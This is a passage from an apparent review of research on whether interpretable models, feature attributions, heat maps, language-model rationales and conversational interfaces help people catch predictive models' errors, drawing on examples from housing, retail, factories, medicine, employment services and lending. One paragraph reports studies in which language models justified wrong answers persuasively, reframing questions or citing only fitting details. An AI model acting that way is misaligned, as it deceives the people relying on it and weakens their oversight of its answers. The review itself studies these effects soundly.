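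To find out why, the researchers carried out 31 interviews with 14 people, ten of whom made the allocation decisions. They concluded that part of the reason was "overconfident troubleshooting", in which people reject an interpretable model's recommendation because they overestimate how well they understand a complex process.

Suppose a store has sold 10, 12 and then 30 of a certain handbag over three weeks, and the model gives these weeks weights of 20%, 30% and 50%. It recommends sending about 21 bags. The employee thinks this is too many, looks at the formula and sees that most of the figure comes from last week's sales. She remembers a street fair near the store, decides that the 30 was a fluke and sends 12. She may be right, since the formula has no information about street fairs. But if the bag is becoming popular, the store will run out. The interviews showed that employees often constructed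 this kind of story about how the model had reached its recommendation, and then overruled the model. The opaque model didn't show them any steps on which to base such a story.

The employees also knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the opaque model. Allocation is uncertain work, and people who are unsure often look to what others with the same experience have done. The researchers call this "social proofing the algorithm", and Brown quotes their view that the result came from the combination of peer involvement and the employees' inability to interrogate the model.

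This makes the study weaker evidence about interpretability than its title suggests. The two models differed in how easy they were to follow, how much data they used and who had vouched for them. To separate the effects of these differences, the company would have needed to try other versions, such as a three-week average that respected colleagues had also helped to test. The employees might have accepted that one as readily.

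The study also doesn't show that the employees judged individual recommendations better when they could not question them. They may have followed a generally accurate model more often, which helps even people who cannot tell right advice from wrong. In that case, the advantage depends on the opaque model staying accurate. If a faulty data feed doubled the recorded sales for one region, employees who had stopped questioning the model would probably send that region too much stock.

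### Two opposite mistakes

People pricing flats corrected an interpretable model too little when it made a large mistake, while people allocating stock overruled one too often. The difference probably comes from what each group knew. Someone who has never sold an apartment has no independent idea of what a third bathroom is worth, and so accepts the formula's figure. An experienced employee has her own ideas about every handbag, and when she can see the formula, she can find specific points to disagree with.

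Novices therefore risk relying on the model too much (a higher *w*), and confident professionals risk relying on it too little (a lower *r*). Better decisions require a wider gap between *r* and *w*, and neither study found that reading the model widened it.

This explanation is a conjecture, because nobody has given both groups the same task and the same models. A bank could test its prediction that new officers rely too much on a points score, especially for unusual applicants, and that veterans override the score too often on routine files.

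### Letting people adjust the output

Another argument for interpretable models is that people will use a model only if they feel they have some control over it. In an earlier version of their paper, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that people often resist leaving decisions to algorithms but can be supportive if they are allowed to review and modify the predictions first. They cite Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), who found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly.

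The finding is about willingness to use a model, and whether greater willingness improves decisions depends on what people would otherwise have done. The apartment data allow a rough comparison. People without a model missed the true price by $331,000 on average, people who could adjust a model's estimate freely missed by about $235,000, and the model alone missed by about $178,000. Letting people adjust the estimate therefore reduces their average error by almost $100,000 if they would otherwise ignore the model, but increases it by more than $50,000 if they would otherwise adopt the estimate unchanged. For flats like the one with two bathrooms, however, people's adjustments improved on the model's estimate. Limiting the size of adjustments would reduce the harm on ordinary flats, but it would also stop people from fixing an error of half a million dollars.

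People can adjust a model's output without being able to interpret the model. Participants with an opaque model were as free to change the price as the others, and they made better adjustments on the overpriced flats. According to Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people become more willing to use a system when they can modify it, even if their modifications have no effect. Staff may therefore like an adjustable, interpretable model for reasons that have little to do with how well they decide.

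### How far do these findings generalise?

The apartment experiments were large and preregistered, and their main results appeared more than once. But the claim that seeing a model makes its mistakes harder to notice rests on only three unusual apartments across the four experiments. Two of the three were invented, and the models overpriced all of them for the same reason. People might react differently to a price that is too low, or to an error caused by something missing from the formula.

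Missing information is probably the more common problem in real work. Psychologists call it the broken-leg problem, after a story about a model that accurately predicts whether someone will go to the cinema this week. Anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should ignore the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues list many cases in which users have information that the model lacks. A judge can see how a defendant behaves in court, and a doctor has the full mammogram when the risk model uses only age, tumour density and five yes-or-no facts about the tumour's shape.

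An interpretable model should help most in this situation, because a reader can check whether the score already accounts for the important fact, such as the decorator's new contract. The apartment experiments tested this only weakly. People with the two-feature model could see six facts that the model did not use, but using them would have added almost nothing to its accuracy, and the participants were not experts who might have known when one of those facts mattered.

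The tasks were also short, and nobody used the model for months, learned where it tended to fail or discussed it with colleagues. The Tapestry employees were experienced, but they all worked for one company, in a job that people find highly uncertain. DeStefano and colleagues limit their conclusion to decisions made under such uncertainty. A hospital pharmacist checking a dose against a known limit has less room to invent reasons for overruling a model, so overconfident troubleshooting may be much rarer there.

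Finally, both studies compared models of equal or similar accuracy. This is the right way to isolate the effect of presentation, but a bank rarely has to choose between equally accurate models. If its opaque model is more accurate, these experiments seem to weaken the case for replacing it, because the officers can't be counted on to make up for the lost accuracy. If the interpretable model is more accurate, perhaps because its developers could read and repair it, the officers benefit even if they don't read the model themselves.

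### What interpretability offers auditors and developers

In the apartment experiments, interpretability helped the researchers find an error. Before any participant had seen a prediction, they could tell from the coefficients that the models would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they invented apartments that would expose the mistake. With an opaque model, they would have had to try many combinations of inputs and hope that one revealed an error.

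They were looking for faults in the model as a whole, while the participants were estimating the price of a particular flat. A developer who finds such a fault can correct it once for every future case, whereas an officer has to notice it again in each application. Doctors who corrected the asthma rule in the pneumonia model would likewise have been doing a developer's job rather than deciding how to treat a particular patient.

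Readable models also help auditors. A court that relies on a risk score may need to be sure that the score does not use race or a proxy for it, and a visible formula lets an outsider check which inputs it uses. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues accept this as a reason to want interpretable models, whatever their effect on individual decisions. They also mention that people may be more willing to adopt simple models because they find them appealing. Employees at Tapestry, however, accepted the simpler model less.

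Specialists can misread models too. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite Kaur and colleagues' finding that data scientists over-trusted and misused two interpretability tools, one of them the additive models from the InterpretML package. A bank would therefore be wise to test its auditors on planted errors, as the apartment researchers did with their participants, before relying on them to catch real ones.

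Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the model's workings from the people who make individual decisions until they ask to see them. The officer would use only the score for most files and open the formula when something about an applicant seemed odd. The researchers did not test this, and it would work only if she recognised the odd files without help.

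## Do explanations attached to an opaque model help people catch its errors?

Experiments suggest that explanations help people catch an opaque model's errors mainly when they point to something people can quickly check. Factory workers who saw where a model had located a possible defect caught more of its mistakes. In most other experiments, explanations changed little or led people to follow the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. At one employment service, they made some decisions worse. In all of these studies, the explanation appeared once and people could not ask for more.

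### What an attribution contains

A feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) based on the theory of cooperative games, where players earn a sum together and must divide it fairly. In SHAP, the inputs are the players, and the sum is the gap between an applicant's score and the average score.

Suppose the bank's average risk score is 40, the decorator scores 71, and the model uses only two facts about him, his irregular income and his short trading history. The software calculates a score for each combination of these facts. When it leaves a fact out, it fills in values from other applicants and averages the resulting scores.

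| Facts about the decorator | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Irregular income only | 50 |
| Short trading history only | 45 |
| Both | 71 |

Adding the irregular income first raises the score by 10, from 40 to 50. Adding it second raises the score by 26, from 45 to 71. SHAP averages the two, so irregular income gets 18 points. The same steps give the trading history 5 or 21, which averages to 13. The officer then sees:

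71 = 40 + 18 (irregular income) + 13 (short trading history)

With more inputs, SHAP averages over every order in which the software could add them:

φⱼ = average over all orders of [*v*(*S* and *j*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here φⱼ is the amount for input *j*, *S* is the set of inputs that come before *j* in a given order, and *v* is the score computed from a set of inputs. Ten inputs can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so the software usually uses shortcuts.

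The amounts always add up to the score, but they are easy to misread. Say the bank refuses anyone above 55, and the officer finds that the decorator's trading history was recorded wrongly and is actually quite typical. She subtracts 13 from 71, gets 58, and still refuses him. With the correct history, the model would have scored him at about 50, so he should have had the loan. Her subtraction is wrong because 16 of his 31 extra points came from the combination of the two facts. SHAP split those points evenly between them, but correcting the history removes all 16.

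An attribution also describes the model, not the borrower, so the officer would see the same amounts whether the decorator was going to repay or default. She can at least notice what is missing. If his new contract isn't listed, the model probably hasn't taken it into account.

A heat map does a similar job for images. One method, occlusion sensitivity, covers one small patch of the picture at a time, reruns the model, and records how much the output changes. Suppose a model gives an X-ray a 0.90 probability of showing a lung lesion. If covering a patch of the upper lung lowers this to 0.35, the patch gets a strong colour. If covering the shoulder lowers it only to 0.89, the shoulder stays pale. The radiologist learns where the model's evidence is, but can't tell from the colour whether it is a tumour or something else, such as a rib crossing a blood vessel.

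### Heat maps in a factory and in radiology

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from people doing their own jobs. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) report an experiment with one shift of workers at a Siemens electronics factory. Each worker had 35 minutes to sort 200 product images into faultless and defective. Everyone saw a picture of a faultless product for comparison and a quality score from the model. One of two randomly assigned groups also saw a heat map of where the defect might be. The scores were the same for both groups, so only the heat maps could explain a difference in performance.

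The researchers repeated the comparison with 113 radiologists in the United States, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a person's accuracy on faulty or diseased images and their accuracy on sound ones.

| | Right predictions followed | Wrong predictions overruled | Balanced accuracy | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory, score only | 93.5% | 86.4% | 88.6% | 95.6% |
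| Factory, score and heat map | 98.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Radiology, score only | 72.4% | 57.7% | 79.1% | 82.2% |
| Radiology, score and heat map | 82.1% | 50.8% | 83.8% | 82.2% |

In the factory, the heat maps helped workers follow more of the model's correct predictions and overrule more of its wrong ones, and workers still took only about five seconds per image. They found 93% of the defective products, compared with 82% for workers who saw only the score. Nearly three-quarters of the workers with heat maps did better than the model alone. The experiment had no group working without a model, so it can't show full complementary performance, but few studies of explanations come this close.

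The radiologists' results were more mixed. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the heat maps did not help them find disease. The maps did help with healthy patients. Radiologists correctly cleared about 77% of the healthy images with heat maps and 68% without, as calculated from the balanced accuracy. But those with heat maps overruled fewer of the model's mistakes.

Senoner and colleagues predicted that heat maps would help people both to follow right predictions and to overrule wrong ones. Among the radiologists, only the first happened. Their *r* rose by almost ten points and their *w* by about seven. This is a good trade when the model is usually right, but it mostly reflects a greater tendency to follow the model, whether it is right or wrong. The gap between the two rates, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, grew by only three points, compared with more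 than fifteen in the factory.

The kind of mistake may explain part of the difference. The radiology model alone missed more than a quarter of the lesions, and a heat map does little to help radiologists find a lesion the model missed, because they still have to search the whole image. A factory worker can compare the product with a picture of a faultless one, whatever the heat map shows.

### When the model is systematically wrong

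Senoner and colleagues used models that made ordinary mistakes. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether heat maps would keep clinicians from being misled by a model with a built-in bias. They gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

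The clinicians then saw predictions from a standard model for some patients and from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased for others. One biased model, for example, diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The heat maps' effect on the biased model's harm was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). They may have helped somewhat, but even a 7.2-point improvement would fall well short of undoing the 11.3-point loss.

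A heat map could in principle have revealed the bias by colouring a part of the X-ray that has nothing to do with pneumonia. The clinician would have to recognize this as a sign that the advice was worthless, and then still make the diagnosis herself. The factory worker's job is much easier, because once he looks at the coloured spot and sees that nothing is missing there, he has nearly finished judging the product.

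### A list of reasons at the employment office

Attributions can also make professionals reject advice they should have followed. Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, report a field experiment at a public employment service in an EU country. Counsellors there judge whether each newly registered jobseeker is likely to remain unemployed for a year or more. The researchers trained a boosted-tree model to rate this risk as low, medium or high, and the counsellors could keep or change the rating.

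The experiment ran from October 2019 to June 2020 in six job centres. In three of them, 77 counsellors saw the rating and the underlying probability. In the other three, 79 counsellors also saw six factors chosen with SHAP. For a high-risk rating, these were the six that raised the person's estimated risk the most. In December 2021 the researchers looked up who had stayed unemployed.

The researchers expected trouble where a listed factor contradicted what counsellors already believed. To find such a factor, they looked at the centres without SHAP and compared the characteristics that went with a high rating from the model with those that went with counsellors changing the rating. College education stood out because the model tended to treat it as a sign of higher risk, while counsellors tended to lower graduates' ratings.

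Among 5,728 high-risk ratings, seeing SHAP explanations lowered the accuracy of the final assessment by about 3.5 percentage points when they did not list college education, and by about a further 10 points when they did. The researchers compared these cases with ones in the other centres where SHAP would have listed college education if it had been switched on, so the result does not simply mean that graduates are harder to assess.

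Much of the extra damage came from counsellors overriding the model's ratings. In cases where college education was on the SHAP list, or would have been if the list had been shown, counsellors who changed a high-risk rating were less likely to be right than those who kept it. For a given probability from the model, the gap was about 16 percentage points without SHAP and about 28 with it. The counsellors' confidence also rose when they kept the rating and fell when they changed it.

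Wan and colleagues explain this by salience. A counsellor who reads that a degree makes long unemployment more likely finds the claim absurd, focuses on it, and pays less attention to the other five factors. On the screen, the attribution looks very much like a claim that degrees cause unemployment, though it isn't one. Staff at Tapestry seem to have reacted similarly when they saw a sales formula and found a step to disagree with.

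The experiment had only three job centres on each side, so a difference between the centres could be mistaken for an effect of the explanations, especially in the overall drop of 3.5 points. The result for college education is safer, since a centre that was worse at assessing people would be worse with other jobseekers too. The experiment also overlapped with the first months of the pandemic, when counsellors' experience of how quickly graduates find work may have been a poor guide. Wan and colleagues accept that in other circumstances the human belief could be correct, and noticing the conflict would then improve the decision.

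### What the pooled results show

Explanations helped in the factory and hurt in the job centres, and the average effect across many studies falls between the two. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer and colleagues, 2022) found that people who saw a model's predictions with explanations did better than people working alone. They did no better than people who saw predictions without explanations, so the benefit came from the predictions.

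*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, person and model together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Showing people an explanation made no significant difference.

An average effect near zero could mean that explanations do nothing, or that they help in some tasks and harm in others. A bank needs to know whether they help or harm in its officers' tasks. The meta-analyses can't show this because they combine very different tasks and kinds of explanation.

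There is also little evidence compared with the number of methods available. According to Bug.hr's *Samo 0,7 % objašnjive AI testirano na ljudima*, researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reviewed 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that only 126 (0.7%) supported their claims of explainability with tests on people. The researchers had expected 30% to 40%.

### Explanations written by a language model

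Most of the studies in these meta-analyses predate the widespread use of language models, which can justify even a bad recommendation in fluent prose. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) reports that language models asked to explain a wrong answer often made it look right, for example by reframing the question or presenting only the details that fitted. The human raters agreed poorly with one another, so the study is better evidence of what models can write than of how often people are misled by it.

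*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, tested how explanations affect real selection decisions in a field experiment at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures. The researchers asked 72 experts and 156 community screeners to decide which of 48 proposals for improving access to health care should go on to the next round. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no model, a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4 (a 2023 model) listing any criteria the proposal failed, or the same kind of recommendation with a written rationale.

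In this early version, screeners with either kind of advice were nine percentage points more likely to fail a proposal. The written rationales had no extra effect when GPT-4 recommended passing a proposal, or failing it on an objective criterion that screeners could settle from facts. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on a subjective criterion, screeners followed the advice 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. This was true of both experts and non-experts.

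More compliance is a problem only if the advice is bad, and the researchers have since changed their account of decision quality. In a conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,002 screening decisions and reported that advice with or without rationales led to better decisions than no advice, but that adding rationales increased compliance without further improving decisions.

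The 2026 version is less favourable to rationales. It concludes that "black-box recommendations improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*). Screeners followed advice to reject especially often when it came with a rationale, so they turned down more proposals that an independent expert panel would have kept. The researchers now say that the rationales reduced productive overrides because people read persuasive text instead of checking the proposal.

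In 2025 a rationale added nothing to a recommendation that was already useful, and by 2026 it seemed to cancel the benefit. The quotation doesn't fully support the newer claim. Even if recommendations alone were significantly better than no advice, and recommendations with rationales were not, the two kinds of advice may not differ significantly from each other. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary on a technology firm's blog, reports that overall agreement with GPT-4 was roughly 75% with or without a rationale, compared with 54% among screeners who had not seen the advice. If that is right, the rationales mainly changed which recommendations screeners followed, so that they followed more of the recommendations to reject.

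Okoone reports that the standard of quality was the judgement of four experts, and nobody knows whether the rejected proposals would have worked.

### Skin lesions

The evidence is firmer in medicine, where an experiment on skin lesions suggests that the reader's expertise matters. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes the study, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Laypeople and primary care physicians diagnosed lesions from photographs. They saw a model's prediction alone, with a language model's explanation, or with pictures of similar lesions.

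Explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by 13.4% when the prediction was right, more than either alternative. When the prediction was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with an explanation and by 14.6% with the prediction alone. If these figures are percentage points, explained advice helps laypeople only when the model is right on more than about 61% of lesions. The explanations also often made people more confident in wrong answers. Many described features that were ambiguous or hard to see in the photograph, and laypeople couldn't reliably tell whether the description fitted.

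Physicians were harder to mislead. Their accuracy improved by 25.8% with the prediction alone and by 17.7% with the prediction and an explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant. With explanations, their confidence matched their accuracy better, which could be useful in a clinic where an unsure doctor can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

### The same kind of explanation in two tasks

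Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found very different results in two reasoning tasks. The first used visual puzzles in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern. In this task, 27 people answered each puzzle three times, first alone, then after seeing a model's answer, and then after seeing an explanation, which was either a text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet (a 2025 model) or a heat map. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the answer, and 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer, but it rose when they saw the explanation.

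For the next study, the researchers picked puzzles so that the model's answer was right on six out of ten, and gave different people different aids. They then did the same with questions from the American law school admission test, using answers from ChatGPT-5, released in 2025. Twenty people used each aid. These are the main results:

| Task and aid | Chose the model's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the model was wrong | Accuracy |
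|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, model-written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Law questions, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Law questions, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Law questions, expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Law questions, model-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The middle column is stricter than a count of overrides, because a person who rejects a wrong answer can still pick another wrong one.

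The puzzle results first attracted attention as evidence against explanations. In the original abstract, Cohen and colleagues described a "Persuasion Paradox" and wrote that explanations substantially suppressed people's ability to recover from the model's errors. A revision, which SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) dates to 18 August 2026, dropped this language. The revised paper reports that neither recovery (*p* = 0.055) nor accuracy differed significantly between the aids.

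The comparison has another weakness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answers that came with written explanations, while DCNet, a specialised model, supplied the ones that came with probabilities. The two groups therefore had different wrong answers to catch, and DCNet's may have been easier to spot. The gap between 16.2% and 37.5% is large enough to justify a bigger experiment, but for now it is weak evidence that explanations make errors harder to catch.

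The result on the law questions was stronger and in the opposite direction. People who saw the model's explanations followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were significantly more accurate than the other groups, and were the only group to exceed the model's own accuracy of 60%. They still left more than half of the model's mistakes uncorrected.

A larger study makes it harder to generalize from this result. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues gave 559 people ten problems in the style of the same law school test. Some saw only the model's answer, some first read its full reasoning trace (the text a model produces before its answer), and some saw a summary of the trace next to the answer. People who saw the summary performed about as well as those who saw only the answer. A summary of a trace may be harder to use than an explanation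 written for the reader, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Still, only the smaller one suggests that written reasons improve decisions on logic problems.

### Can the reader check the answer?

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld (2023) propose a reason for much of this in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the reader verify the model's answer. Many explanations instead show how the model reached its answer, and most tasks give the reader no easy way to check it.

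Finding the way out of a maze takes a while, but if a model draws its route, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes in five studies with 731 people (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2023). According to SmarterArticles, they found that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against what they stand to gain. Harder tasks, easier explanations and more money at stake changed how much people over-relied on the model.

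One can put the choice in a simple form. A person has a reason to check the model's answer if

(1 − *a*) · *d* · *L* > *c*

where *a* is the chance that the model is right, *d* is the chance that a check would catch and correct a mistake, *L* is the cost of a mistake, and *c* is the cost of the check. Suppose the bank's model is right 80% of the time, a check corrects nine mistakes in ten, and the officer would give up an hour of her time to avoid a wrong decision. The left side is then 0.2 × 0.9 × 60, or about 11 minutes. She will do a check that takes three minutes, but not one that takes as long as a 20-minute assessment of her own.

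An explanation can help by lowering *c* or raising *d*. If it does neither, a busy officer will sensibly skip the check, and the explanation can only affect how much she trusts the score.

This fits the factory case well. The heat map showed workers where to look and the reference picture showed what should be there, so they could compare the two at a glance. It also fits the case of the radiologists, who learned where to look but still had to decide whether a shadow was a lesion. In the vignettes, a heat map on an irrelevant part of the X-ray could give the clinician reason to distrust the model's diagnosis, but it didn't help them find the right one.

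The early MIT Solve results also fit this pattern. Rationales made screeners more likely to follow recommendations on the subjective criteria, where there was little to check, but not on the objective ones. Screeners who engaged more with a recommendation to fail a proposal on objective grounds, as measured by mouse clicks, were more likely to override it, particularly if they had a rationale to examine. Similarly, people answering a law question can reread the passage to check whether an explanation describes it correctly, whereas laypeople looking at a skin lesion may not know what an irregular border looks like.

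Other results fit this account less well. At the employment service, nobody could verify a prediction about the coming year, so the account correctly implies that SHAP would not help. But it doesn't explain why SHAP did harm, which requires something like Wan and colleagues' point about salience. The expert-written explanations of law questions were presumably as easy to check against the passage as the model-written ones, yet people did much worse with them. The visual puzzles also fit poorly. A reader can check the claim that each row contains one more triangle than the last by counting, yet written explanations did not improve accuracy. Checking a written description against a picture may be tedious, but nobody measured how long it took.

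The main weakness of the account as it stands is that no result can contradict it if researchers decide that an explanation was easy to check only after seeing that it helped. To test it fairly, researchers would first measure how long people take to check answers with an explanation and how long they take to solve the same problems without a model. They would then use those times to predict, before running the main experiment, which explanations would widen the gap between *r* and *w*.

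An explanation that is easy to check may still not help people catch errors unless the check comes out differently when the model is wrong. Dust on a Siemens product could set off the model, but a worker who looks at the coloured area will see dust and not a missing component. A list of SHAP amounts doesn't expose errors in this way, since "irregular income, +18" looks just as sensible for a decorator who will repay as for one who won't.

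The bank could make its explanations more like the heat map by showing officers the evidence behind each reason. Instead of "irregular income, +18", the screen could show the four months when the decorator's bank statements record no payments from clients. The officer could check those months in a minute and might find that he had moved his business to another account.

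## What changes when people can ask a predictive model follow-up questions?

People are faster and more accurate at working out how a predictive model behaves when they can type questions to it than when they have to search a dashboard. Experiments have not yet shown that asking questions improves their decisions. In one experiment on loan applications, people who could ask questions followed more of the model's wrong recommendations than people who saw only its advice.

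The decorator's case shows why follow-up questions ought to help. The loan officer wrongly refused him after she tried to correct his score by subtracting SHAP points. If she could have asked what he would score with a typical trading history, the software could have rerun the model and shown her that his score would be under the bank's limit.

### From a typed question to an answer

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-step system for answering follow-up questions about any model that sorts the rows of a table into classes.

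1. A language model translates the question into a short command. For example, "What are the three most important features for people older than thirty-five?" becomes "filter age greater than 35 and topk 3".
2. Ordinary software carries out the command. It might select some of the rows, change an input, run the predictive model again, compute an attribution or count the model's errors.
3. The software inserts the results into a sentence that the developers wrote in advance.

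The language model only translates, so it can't make up a figure in the answer.

Slack and colleagues give an example with a model that predicts diabetes. A user asks what the model predicts for patients over 30, and what it would predict if their body mass index (BMI) were ten points higher. The software runs the model on these patients, then adds ten to each BMI and runs it again. The share predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%. The user then asks how important BMI is for this group, and learns that it ranks about third of eight features on average. When she asks which two features matter more "for these people", the software uses the last group she mentioned and names glucose and a measure of family history.

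Like attributions, these answers describe only the model, so the first doesn't mean that gaining weight would cause diabetes in another 17% of the patients.

The translation can also go wrong. Slack and colleagues trained T5, a language model Google released in 2019, on tens of thousands of automatically generated pairs of questions and commands. On test questions about the diabetes data, 76.8% of its commands exactly matched the correct one. For questions that combined operations in ways that did not appear in its training data, the figure was 51.2%. The software allows only valid commands, but a valid command can still be the wrong one, and the user then gets an accurate answer to a question she didn't ask. Each answer therefore repeats the condition it used, such as "age greater than 30", so she can notice the mistake. A newer language model would probably translate better, but it could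 still choose the wrong command.

TalkToModel also tries to choose a faithful attribution. It runs SHAP and several versions of another method, takes the features that each ranks highest, and adds small random changes to them. It then measures

sensitivity = average of | *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with its top features changed) |

where *f*(*x*) is the model's prediction for case *x*. If a method has found the features that matter, changing them should move the prediction a lot, so the system uses the method with the highest sensitivity. This picks the best of the available methods, though even the best may give a misleading picture.

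### Knowing the model and making the decision

Slack and colleagues tested the system against a popular point-and-click dashboard. They recruited 45 healthcare workers, nearly all without training in machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it. Everyone answered ten multiple-choice questions about the diabetes model, five with each tool. One question was whether glucose mattered more than age for the prediction about a particular patient.

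The healthcare workers answered 86% of the questions with TalkToModel and 75% with the dashboard, and marked the rest as impossible to determine. Of the answers they gave, 92% were right with TalkToModel and 66% with the dashboard, which comes to about 79% and 49% of all questions. Across both groups of participants, the median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard.

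These differences are large, but they are about finding information. Nearly half of the healthcare workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions that required them to open the right tab, select the right patient and rank the features. A better-designed dashboard might have narrowed the gap.

The study also did not ask anyone to diagnose a patient. A participant with a perfect score would know that glucose mattered more than age in the model's prediction for patient 49, but not whether the patient had diabetes. To make better decisions, she would need to know when to disagree with the model. Slack and colleagues warn that making models easier to understand could give people a false sense of trust.

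*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021), an earlier paper by Liu, Lai and Tan, did measure decisions. It reports large randomised experiments on three prediction tasks, some with cases unlike those the model had learned from. People found the model's help more useful when they could interact with its explanations, but their performance improved little. The paper suggests that interaction may reinforce people's biases. For instance, an officer who distrusts the self-employed could change the decorator's employment status, see his score fall and take that as confirmation, without trying the inputs that might count in his favour.

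### Loan decisions with a conversational assistant

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether conversation improves loan decisions. The 306 participants, recruited online, judged ten loan applications that each listed eleven facts about the applicant. For each application, they made a first decision, saw a model's recommendation and then decided again. The researchers chose the applications so that the model was right on seven of the ten.

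One group saw only the recommendation. The other four could also look into the model in five ways: by seeing how one feature generally affects its predictions, which features mattered most for this applicant, what smallest change would reverse the prediction, what the model would predict for an edited application, and which path through a decision tree led to the result. The groups differed in how they reached this information:

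- The second group used a dashboard with a tab for each method.
- The third used a chat in which they picked questions from buttons.
- The fourth used a similar chat that directed them to the three features they had named as reasons for their first decision.
- The fifth typed questions freely to an assistant built on GPT-4.

He and colleagues report how often each group was right and how often it agreed with the model. Since everyone saw the same ten cases, these two figures are enough to work out *r* and *w*, the rates at which people followed right and wrong advice. With *a* = 0.7,

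*r* = (agreement + accuracy − 0.3) / 1.4

*w* = 0.5 + (agreement − accuracy) / 0.6

| | Accuracy | Agreement with the model | Right advice followed (*r*) | Wrong advice followed (*w*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 62% | 74% | 76% | 70% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| Chat with buttons | 67% | 89% | 90% | 87% |
| Chat about the person's own reasons | 64% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
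| Chat with GPT-4 | 63% | 89% | 87% | 93% |

The published figures are rounded, so the last column could be off by about two points. Even so, each of the four interfaces clearly made people follow more right advice and also more wrong advice, and none widened the gap between the two. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and every group did worse than the model alone.

He and colleagues also looked at cases where people were initially right and the model was wrong. Without explanations, people kept their correct answer 57% of the time on average. This fell to 29% with the dashboard and 11% with GPT-4, and the difference between those two was also significant. The other two chats did not differ significantly from the dashboard on this measure.

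The tests found no significant difference between the conversational interface and the dashboard in how well people understood the model or how much they trusted it, although the abstract claims that the conversational interface improved both. When people listed the features that mattered most, those who had talked to GPT-4 matched the model's ranking significantly less well than the other groups that received explanations.

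He et al. suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people who have seen an explanation think they understand more than they do. In their data, people who felt they understood the model better were less likely to keep a correct answer when the model was wrong. This is consistent with the illusion but doesn't establish it, because people who trust a model anyway may both follow it and rate its explanations highly. Some participants also asked the GPT-4 assistant whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy. They could have taken its reply as a second opinion, although the assistant was there to explain the model's prediction.

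The poor result with GPT-4 may have other causes. The researchers added this group later, outside their preregistered plan, so the people in it may have differed from the others. Its members also spent 62 minutes on a task the researchers had expected to take 30, for the same basic payment of £4, and tired people may simply accept advice.

The choice of cases made the test hard for every interface. The model was highly confident in two of its three wrong predictions, so in those two cases the facts in the application probably pointed strongly towards the wrong answer. If an applicant looks safe on all eleven facts but is not creditworthy, asking which facts mattered will only give the officer more reasons to lend. The officer needs information from outside the model, for example from a phone call to a client.

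### Predicting bike rentals with a weak model

People had a better chance of catching errors in the bike-rental experiment by Kruschel and colleagues, because anyone familiar with cycling and weather might notice the model's mistakes. The researchers had deliberately weakened the model, and they also told the 42 participants that it was imperfect.

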